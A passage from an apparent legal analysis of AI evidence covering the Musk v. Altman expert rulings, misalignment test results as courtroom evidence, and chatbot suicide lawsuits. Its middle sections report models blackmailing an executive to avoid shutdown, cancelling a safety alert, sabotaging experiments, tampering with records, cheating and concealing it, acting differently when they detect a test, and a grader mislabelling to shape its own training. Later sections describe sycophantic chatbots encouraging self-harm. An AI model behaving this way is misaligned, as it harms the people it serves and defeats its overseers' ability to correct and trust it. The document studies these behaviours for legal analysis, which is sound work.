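Even if expert testimony meets Rule 702, a judge may exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it could lead jurors to decide for an improper reason, such as fear.

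### Russell's four opinions

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Russell's testimony in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026). Russell's third opinion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental work.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted |
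| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Rests on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they could become potentially catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

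The judge found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. He had not examined OpenAI's safety practices, but she thought his account of AI's power and risks could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She accepted his long experience and the evidence he cited of massive private investment as a basis for his testimony on incentives.

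Russell could therefore tell the jury that AI presents "substantial risks", even though he had not quantified them. The problem with his opinion about catastrophe was the numbers he cited to support it.

### Why the catastrophe opinion failed

Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but at a hearing on 13 March, Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion. He would have had difficulty defending them. In a sworn pretrial deposition, a lawyer had asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell calling this "the right question" and reports that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from. He did not know how the economist Daron Acemoglu had reached a figure of 25 percent,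 other than as a best guess.

This made the estimates hearsay, statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question whoever made the statement. An expert may base an opinion on such material if others in the field would reasonably rely on it. But Gonzalez Rogers quoted an earlier ruling that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter" for it. If Russell had simply repeated Acemoglu's 25 percent, OpenAI could not have asked Acemoglu to explain it.

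The judge treated other warnings similarly. She excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left the company, but allowed testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, about an article on AI regulation that Toner had co-written. A whistleblower's warning is much easier to use in court if the whistleblower testifies.

The remaining ground was Rule 403. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Russell's testimony might make jurors worry about themselves and their families, according to Local News Matters. This problem is unusual because, if AI might kill everyone, every juror is a possible victim, unlike in an ordinary injury trial. The judge reasoned more narrowly, finding unfair prejudice "to the extent" that the opinion relied on "unsupported assertions" of probability, so better support could change the Rule 403 balance. The objection would also matter less in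 a suit for an injunction, which a judge normally decides without a jury.

Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether the extinction risk is real or whether anyone could estimate it reliably. Her ruling does not bind other judges, who have broad discretion over expert evidence.

### A novel percentage that she admitted

In the same order, the judge admitted another disputed number, an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. The defendants' lawyers called his methodology "made up", and the judge said at the hearing that she found it "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*.

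She admitted it because Wazzan had explained how he arrived at it. He had considered Musk's share of the early funding, the stake in OpenAI proposed for Musk in 2017, Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI, and the help he gave besides money. She accepted that a novel question may need a novel method. She left the jury to weigh the complaint that Wazzan had picked convenient factors.

An extinction estimate can therefore be controversial, or even unconvincing to the judge, but the expert must adopt the number and be able to defend each step towards it. Wazzan also had an advantage over Russell, because investors routinely value young companies and he could cite financial literature on how they do it.

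### One to three percent a year

OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said they cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that the risk existed.

The formula that gave the chance of a flood at Huaraz over 30 years also works here. A risk of 1 percent a year gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent over the decade, and 3 percent a year gives 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3 percent. Multiplying 3 percent by ten would give 30 percent, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast.

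The result is close to existing estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 to 25 percent risk is 1.0 to 2.8 percent a year. The figure attributed to Russell may therefore be other people's guesses converted to an annual rate, which would fit his lawyers' statement that he had adopted none of them.

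In the deposition, Russell gave his own figure for the risk that people would accept, about 1 in 100 million a year, which he compared with the danger from asteroids. A risk of one percent a year is a million times that. Even if the one percent estimate were a thousand times too high, the true risk would still be a thousand times what he considers acceptable. His argument therefore doesn't require a precise estimate, but it does require some evidence that the risk exceeds his threshold. A court would also need a legal reason to adopt that threshold. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens gave one in a thousand as an example of a significant risk.

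### What could make an extinction estimate admissible?

Some of the people best known for warning about AI concede that their own estimates of the risk are guesses. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing". Axios also reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99 percent, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A judge looking for a generally accepted method of producing such figures would find none.

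In October 2026, former AI company insiders told the New York City Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. The insiders' phrase is also the civil standard of proof. Politicians can listen to guesses, but in a federal court the insiders would have to explain how they knew.

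An expert could start from a survey of AI researchers. Courts often admit surveys in trademark cases, where the fact in dispute is what shoppers think, such as whether they confuse two brands. A survey of AI researchers shows what they believe, which could help prove that a developer should have known of a danger, but it is much weaker proof of the danger's size.

The answers can also be inconsistent. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which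 may explain the gap, but a defendant's lawyer would ask about it.

**Structured elicitation** would make an expert's estimate easier to defend. Specialists in volcanoes and nuclear safety use it when they have little data. In one version, the organisers first ask participants questions with known answers, and give more weight to the estimates of those who judge their own uncertainty well. The participants then estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster separately.

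Suppose a panel estimates an 80 percent chance that AI will far surpass people within ten years. If it does, the panel estimates a 30 percent chance that such a system pursues aims nobody intended, a 30 percent chance that a system with those aims escapes control, and a 20 percent chance that its escape leads to extinction. Multiplying these invented numbers gives about a 1.4 percent chance of extinction by this route. Halving the last three lowers the result to about 0.2 percent, and doubling them raises it to about 12 percent.

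A judge could see where the estimate came from, and the other side's expert could rerun it with different inputs, as the parties' experts could with the flood model at Hamm. The method has published standards and would do fairly well on two of the *Daubert* questions. But a panel that answers well about volcanoes, or even about current AI systems, has not shown that it can judge a step that has never occurred. Some data could come from AI companies' test results.

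Forecasting records come closest to supplying an error rate, because they show how often a person's earlier predictions came true. The records have to be long to distinguish between small probabilities. If someone gives 300 events a 1 percent chance each, about three should happen, compared with about nine at 3 percent. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction itself, so the court would have to assume that skill at short-term questions carries over to extinction.

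A good forecasting record on other subjects may not make someone good at predicting AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' median was 3 percent. Both groups expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did.

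Structured elicitation probably has the best chance of being admitted under Rule 702, especially if the panel has a forecasting record on some of the steps. Its range would be wide, and a court should exclude an expert who reported only the middle figure. Testimony that gave the full range of 0.2 to 12 percent might be admitted and still do little to help a plaintiff who has to show that harm is likely.

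### What the jury heard

Russell's opinion on catastrophe gave no number, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers's reasons for excluding it were mostly about numbers. On 30 April, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe, argued that she had barred only numerical estimates, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She replied that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

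Molo's reading of the judge's reasons was fair, but she had excluded the whole opinion, and she now gave a broader reason. The case was about a charitable trust, and she would not let it be "sidetracked" into whether AI is safe. Her objection concerned relevance and the jury's time, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would not have met it. NTD reports that when Molo insisted that "we all could die because of AI", the judge said that there were risks and that a federal court might one day hold a trial about them.

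The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, the first witness. He warned that AI could end up "killing us all" if profit-seekers had any control over it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk could explain why he had founded OpenAI without proving that his fear was correct, so he did not need to qualify as an expert. Even so, the judge lost patience with his references to the *Terminator* films. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* quotes her as saying, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case."

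Russell took the stand on 4 May and had 30 minutes for his direct testimony. According to techyes' *Individual vs. systemic risk*, he discussed algorithmic discrimination, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and job losses. OpenAI objected that he was speculating, and the judge told Musk's lawyer to move on. When Russell mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model while discussing cyberattacks, she struck the remark as outside the scope of his testimony.

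Russell told the jury about misalignment and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". But he had not assessed OpenAI's safety policies, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) judged that cross-examination had narrowed the legal relevance of his testimony. That criticism seems right, because evidence that the whole industry is in a dangerous race does not show that one company broke a promise.

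### Had OpenAI contradicted itself?

In its motion against Russell, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the Midas Project, a civil society group, accused the company of a double standard. Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. OpenAI had also warned on its website that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the company's restructuring.

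OpenAI could consistently object to the percentages, since the 2023 statement contains none and a person can take a danger seriously while doubting that anyone has measured it. Its attack on Russell's opinion as a whole is harder to defend, because he proposed to say that AI's risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them, which is very close to what OpenAI had published. The company's better argument was that the danger had little to do with whether it had broken its commitments to Musk, and the judge eventually took much the same view.

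Gonzalez Rogers made a similar criticism of Musk when she told Molo it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology through xAI.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The dismissal depended on when Musk sued, so Russell's excluded opinion probably could not have changed the result.

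## Laboratory tests of misalignment as courtroom evidence

In *Musk v. Altman*, Russell had no reliable figure for the risk of catastrophe, but AI developers do measure how often their models misbehave in tests. Some of the best-known figures come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The study could be evidence in a suit over a later injury.

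### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several companies the same fictional job. Each model played "Alex", an assistant that read all of a company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive named Kyle Johnson, who was having an affair, was about to replace Alex with another model. The researchers had instructed Alex to serve American interests but had not told it to threaten Johnson.

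The researchers ran each model 100 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then used it anyway.

When the researchers kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell to 86 percent and GPT-4.1's fell to zero. With neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In a more far-fetched version, most of the ten models in the published results cancelled an emergency alert in at least some runs, leaving the executive to die.

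Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the study's prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and had closed off the honest alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. The emails about the affair also appeared close to those about the shutdown, which may have made the models more likely to use them. Anthropic knew of no case of such misbehavior in real use.

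Newer models do much better on this test. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had used blackmail in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of two of the scenarios. Models from several companies mostly refused to do harm, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in new scenarios and found new failures. One scenario placed models in a fictional AI experiment that a model might object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did. In another scenario, a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch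 and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates because they were looking for failures and searched harder with some models than with others.

The results of tests for cheating have also changed over time. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it. By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). A plaintiff therefore needs test results for the model that injured her, and for roughly the same version.

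### Can it happen, and did it happen here?

Courts have long handled laboratory evidence in suits over toxic chemicals. They distinguish general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the plaintiff's disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a science manual for American judges, explains that studies of groups of people address general causation.

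Suppose a manager plans to replace her company's AI agent, receives an anonymous threat to reveal her affair unless she cancels the plan, and sues the developer. If the agent runs on a model that Anthropic tested, Anthropic's study is good evidence that the model can produce blackmail. It is weak evidence of whether the agent or a resentful colleague wrote this message, and the company's server logs would be far more useful for deciding that.

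People with cancer have no server logs, so courts often turn to statistics. The relative risk, *RR*, is the rate of disease among people exposed to a substance divided by the rate among similar people who were not. The probability that the exposure caused a given case is then:

*Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR*

If 10 in 10,000 people normally get a disease, and 30 in 10,000 do after working with a solvent, the relative risk is 3. Twenty of the 30 cases would not have happened without the solvent, so the probability that it caused any one sick worker's disease is 67 percent. At a relative risk of 2, that probability is exactly 50 percent, so a claim based on this method meets the civil standard of "more likely than not" only if the exposure more than doubles the risk.

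The formula can fail when an exposure brings a disease forward. For example, a chemical might give people an illness at 60 that they would otherwise have had at 70. By age 80, the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same number of cases and the relative risk would be 1, even though every exposed person had lost ten healthy years. The judges' manual treats this as a reason not to rely on the formula. The legal blog Tortini's post *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can compare the groups within shorter periods. That would work here if someone had recorded when each person fell ill.

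With AI, researchers can repeat the same events with one precaution added, which epidemiologists cannot do. This bears on tortious-aspect causation, which is proof that the careless part of the conduct, and not just the conduct as a whole, caused the harm. If the developer carelessly left out a safeguard, the missing safeguard takes the place of the solvent. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's figures.

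| Missing safeguard | Misbehaviour without it | With it | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage (blackmail by Opus 4) | 96% | 37% | 2.6 | 61% |
| An instruction not to disclose confidential information (leaks by Opus 4) | 96% | 75% | 1.3 | 22% |
| Training on Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs (blackmail) | 65% | 19% | 3.4 | 71% |
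| Training on examples of resisting similar temptations (average of three tests) | 22% | 15% | 1.5 | 32% |

The manager could meet the civil standard of proof if the missing safeguard was the instruction about personal affairs. A company whose secrets the agent had leaked could not meet it, because the instruction would have stopped only about a fifth of the leaks. Both conclusions assume that the agent would respond to the safeguard at work as it did in the test.

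Judges sometimes require less proof of causation. Ramakrishnan points to *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Under this approach, the claim of the company whose secrets were leaked might also reach a jury. Ramakrishnan adds that, in practice, courts tend to give plaintiffs some leeway on causation when the proof of carelessness is strong.

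### From infant mice to an electrician

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far an expert may extrapolate from laboratory results. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked with transformer oil containing PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and developed lung cancer. He was a smoker with a family history of cancer, so he argued that the PCBs had "promoted" the disease, according to LSU's *Evidentiary rulings under Daubert standard are to be reviewed*. His experts relied partly on a study of infant mice. According to the official summary on FindLaw, researchers had injected massive, concentrated doses directly into the animals' stomachs or abdomens, and the mice had developed a different kind of tumour from Joiner's.

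The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. According to ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Experts can still use animal studies, but they have to explain why the results apply to people.

The blackmail experiment resembles a high-dose toxicology study. Toxicologists give mice large doses because a normal dose might cause one tumour in 10,000 animals, which a study of 100 would almost certainly miss. Anthropic's researchers increased the pressure on the models and removed their alternatives to bring out behaviour that might otherwise be too rare to see. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 0 percent of trials under the threat of replacement alone and in 80 percent once a conflict over goals was added, so the rate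 can depend heavily on the pressure applied.

The AI evidence is better than Joiner's in one respect, because the researchers tested the models that companies sell, so nobody has to extrapolate from animals to humans. But toxicologists have established methods for estimating the effect of a small dose from that of a large one, while AI researchers have no accepted way to use a 96 percent blackmail rate in a contrived office to estimate the rate in an ordinary one. An expert who told a jury that Opus 4 would probably blackmail a real manager would be extrapolating too far from the data, as Joiner's experts did.

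Real incidents can narrow the analytical gap. Lynch and colleagues mention a volunteer who rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change to a software library. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The manager's expert could narrow the gap further by replaying the events that preceded the threat, using her company's emails and the same version of the model. If the agent wrote a similar threat in 60 of 100 replays, the gap would be small. The replays would be possible only if the developer had kept that version and a court ordered it to provide access.

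Her expert should also read the transcripts, because Anthropic relied mainly on another AI model to decide which runs counted as blackmail. Lynch and colleagues found that such graders can give false answers. They asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an unethical order. When Claude Mythos Preview expected the correct label to help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the labels had the opposite effect. An opposing lawyer would raise this under Rule 702.

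### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when researchers study tumours in mice. In one version of the 2025 study, the researchers told Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. It concluded that it was in a test in 65 percent of 500 runs, and that the situation was real in 21 percent. A developer could therefore argue that the tests show only how a model behaves when it believes the situation is fictional.

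Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test, so recognising a test seems to have improved its behaviour. But this is only a correlation, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what drives its actions.

Lynch and colleagues cite a more direct experiment, in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it is being tested. The model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. The suppression may have had other effects, so 7 percent may not be the true rate, but the result casts doubt on the original rate of zero.

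Models' ability to recognise tests also makes the perfect scores of later Claude models weaker evidence. Haiku 4.5, the first of these models, remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic declined to publish its full results on these scenarios. In the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it), quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic wrote of this test behaviour that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations. Anthropic has since reported that its new training also improves behaviour in tests quite unlike the blackmail scenario, which is better evidence. Still, even if a model never recognised a test, 100 runs without blackmail would be consistent with a true blackmail rate of up to about 3 percent.

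A model may still misbehave when it detects that it is being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

These tests probably overstate how often models would misbehave in ordinary offices, because they close off every honest option. They probably also make newer models look safer than they are, because those models can recognize that they are being tested. Nobody knows the size of either error, so a plaintiff cannot present 96 percent as a real-world frequency, nor can a developer present zero as proof of safety.

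### Proof that the company knew

The study is more useful to the manager as evidence of what Anthropic knew. She would need to show only that the company had seen enough to warrant precautions, not how often blackmail happens in real offices. Anthropic itself advised caution about giving current models sensitive information with little human oversight. If it then sold her employer an agent for that kind of work without any monitoring, she could quote the advice to the jury. Ramakrishnan notes that proof of such knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which a jury may add to compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a serious risk.

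The Gilead ruling requires California courts to judge foreseeability as of the time of the company's decision, so it matters when the company learned of the risk. Anthropic knew about Opus 4's blackmail when it released the model, because it described the behavior in the system card published at the same time. But it released Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 2024, before these experiments. A plaintiff injured by that model would have to rely on Anthropic's later decision to keep selling it.

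The hearsay rule, which kept other people's estimates out of Russell's testimony, would not keep out Anthropic's own publications. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it as evidence. For a company, this includes statements by authorised spokespeople and statements employees make about their work while employed there. A plaintiff suing Anthropic could in principle quote its chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The judge could still exclude the remark as irrelevant or prejudicial. It is also better evidence of what Amodei believed than of the actual risk.

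The same remark would be hearsay against OpenAI if the plaintiff offered it to prove that the risk exists, and so would Anthropic's finding about GPT-4.1. But the plaintiff could offer that finding to show that OpenAI had received a warning, because that use doesn't depend on whether the finding was correct. She would need evidence that somebody responsible at OpenAI had read it.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further and proposes treating an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence of human fault. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. Using safety design this way is sensible, since people chose the safeguards. Inferring intent from the system's pursuit of goals is doubtful in a case like this one, because a model's plan to blackmail someone does not show that anyone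 at the company wanted it to do so.

A plaintiff might also want to tell the jury that Anthropic later changed its training and the blackmail stopped. Under Rule 407, she cannot use steps a company took after an injury, which would have made that injury less likely, to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule exists partly so that companies will not delay repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault. She may use the steps for other purposes, such as proving that better training was feasible if the company denies it.

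If Opus 4 had blackmailed somebody in August 2025, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would bar the plaintiff from using the improved training of later models to prove negligence or a defect. The rule would not apply if Opus 4 was still in use and blackmailed somebody in 2026, because the improvement would have come before the injury. Federal courts have generally held that the rule does not cover the investigation that led to a repair, so test results remain usable. The protection is narrower in California's state courts, because the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

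### Does liability discourage testing?

Each experiment may therefore give a company's future opponents evidence of causation and of what the company knew. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives companies a reason not to investigate. Makers of drugs and cars face the same temptation, but regulators require them to test. Ramakrishnan also gives an example in which missing evidence can protect the developer that makes the riskier choice. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of how customers use it. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download has no such logs, so the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

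Failing to test can itself be negligent, but the victim then has to show what difference a test would have made. Ramakrishnan proposes letting cases of clear malfunction go to the jury without further proof of breach, which would remove part of the advantage a developer gains from not knowing what tests would show.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good safety records help a careful company. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can considerably reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. It also cites aviation, where strict documentation standards have not stifled innovation. Both examples support keeping records, but regulators require nuclear operators and aircraft makers to keep them, so the examples are weak evidence that AI companies would disclose theirs voluntarily. Records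 also mainly help companies that act on what they find. A developer that learns from a test that its model engages in blackmail, and releases the model unchanged, would be in a weaker position in court than if it had never run the test.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, because punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone after failing to look for the danger, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. Lawmakers could also extend the reasoning behind Rule 407 and keep safety tests out of court altogether. Companies would then have less to fear from testing, but injured people would lose some of their best evidence. Federal courts have mostly been unwilling to create a general privilege for companies' self-criticism.

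Anthropic published its study even though it might be used against the company, so fear of liability does not always prevent publication. But Anthropic described the testing as voluntary, and nobody outside the industry can count the experiments that other developers decided not to run. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate the risks and should give independent experts the power to check that they do it properly. A company under such a duty could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant, although it might still choose easy tests if nobody checked them.

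## Deaths and violence after conversations with chatbots

Anthropic's blackmail tests hurt nobody, but several families blame the death of a relative on a more ordinary fault in chatbots, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model tends to flatter its users and agree with them even to their harm. This can arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Sycophancy that leads a chatbot to encourage a suicidal teenager is an alignment failure, but the families' lawyers allege negligence and defective design. The families avoid Wagner's problem with standing in the collider case because their relatives have already died.

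### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became withdrawn, quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the chatbots. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to the chatbot about coming home to it, and the chatbot encouraged him. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

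Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later licensed the technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Judge Anne Conway had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true, so she decided only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

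The defendants argued that nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty to prevent it, which in Florida usually comes from having custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that they never had custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty under a different Florida rule, which covers anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Garcia had alleged that Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. If that is true, people in the industry foresaw this kind of danger before the app existed.

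Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's own claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and that the chatbot's messages went to Sewell, not Garcia.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to defective products and doesn't require the plaintiff to prove carelessness. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. A mother who claimed that a video game inspired a player to stab her son lost her case for this reason.

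Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, but not for her claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The design claims included the app's failure to check users' ages, the lack of any way to report a problem, and the human mannerisms its makers had given the characters. Conway added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, which makes the distinction less strict than it sounds.

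Other courts have taken a similar approach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that judges now ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product. It adds that a company may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments long before trial, even if it eventually wins.

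Sycophancy is harder to classify than a missing age check, because it exists only in the chatbot's words. It is better classed as a design defect, because engineers can measure and reduce it without deciding what the chatbot may say on any subject. A defence lawyer would reply that the jury would still be punishing the company for a conversation. That reply is stronger when the plaintiff relies on one terrible sentence than when she shows that the model agreed for months with nearly everything the user said.

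### Free speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller in an earlier case could invoke the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how words put together by a language model express anyone's ideas.

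The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis "cursory" and notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism is fair in one respect, because if users have a right to hear things, it is not obvious why that right should depend on a human author.

A company may be liable for its chatbot's output even if that output is speech. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld damages against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey had forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Osbourne had not addressed their son or known anything about him. A chatbot is closer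 to the radio station because it responds in real time to what one person has just said he might do.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like Garcia's might offer plaintiffs "false hope". Garcia's case never tested that prediction because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with her on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

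### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened and the conversations continued.

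Other families brought similar suits over the same model, GPT-4o. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes a motion in which the plaintiffs' lawyers list the design choices they blame:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details
- human mannerisms that suggested empathy
- "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions"
- a tendency to keep the conversation going
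- availability at any hour, so that the chatbot could replace other people

Customers like most of these features, and none is a malfunction in the usual sense. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the combination was unreasonably dangerous for people in distress, and that OpenAI could have offered a useful chatbot without it.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules. They say OpenAI first instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm and later instructed it to stay in the conversation. OpenAI can reply that abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person may be dangerous. That would be a good reason if clinicians had advised the change, and a jury would want to see what OpenAI's staff wrote at the time.

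OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It relied on four main points:

| OpenAI's defence | How the Raines can respond |
|---|---|
| It had tested GPT-4o on mental health before release | The tests may not have covered conversations that lasted for months |
| ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times | It also kept talking to him about suicide |
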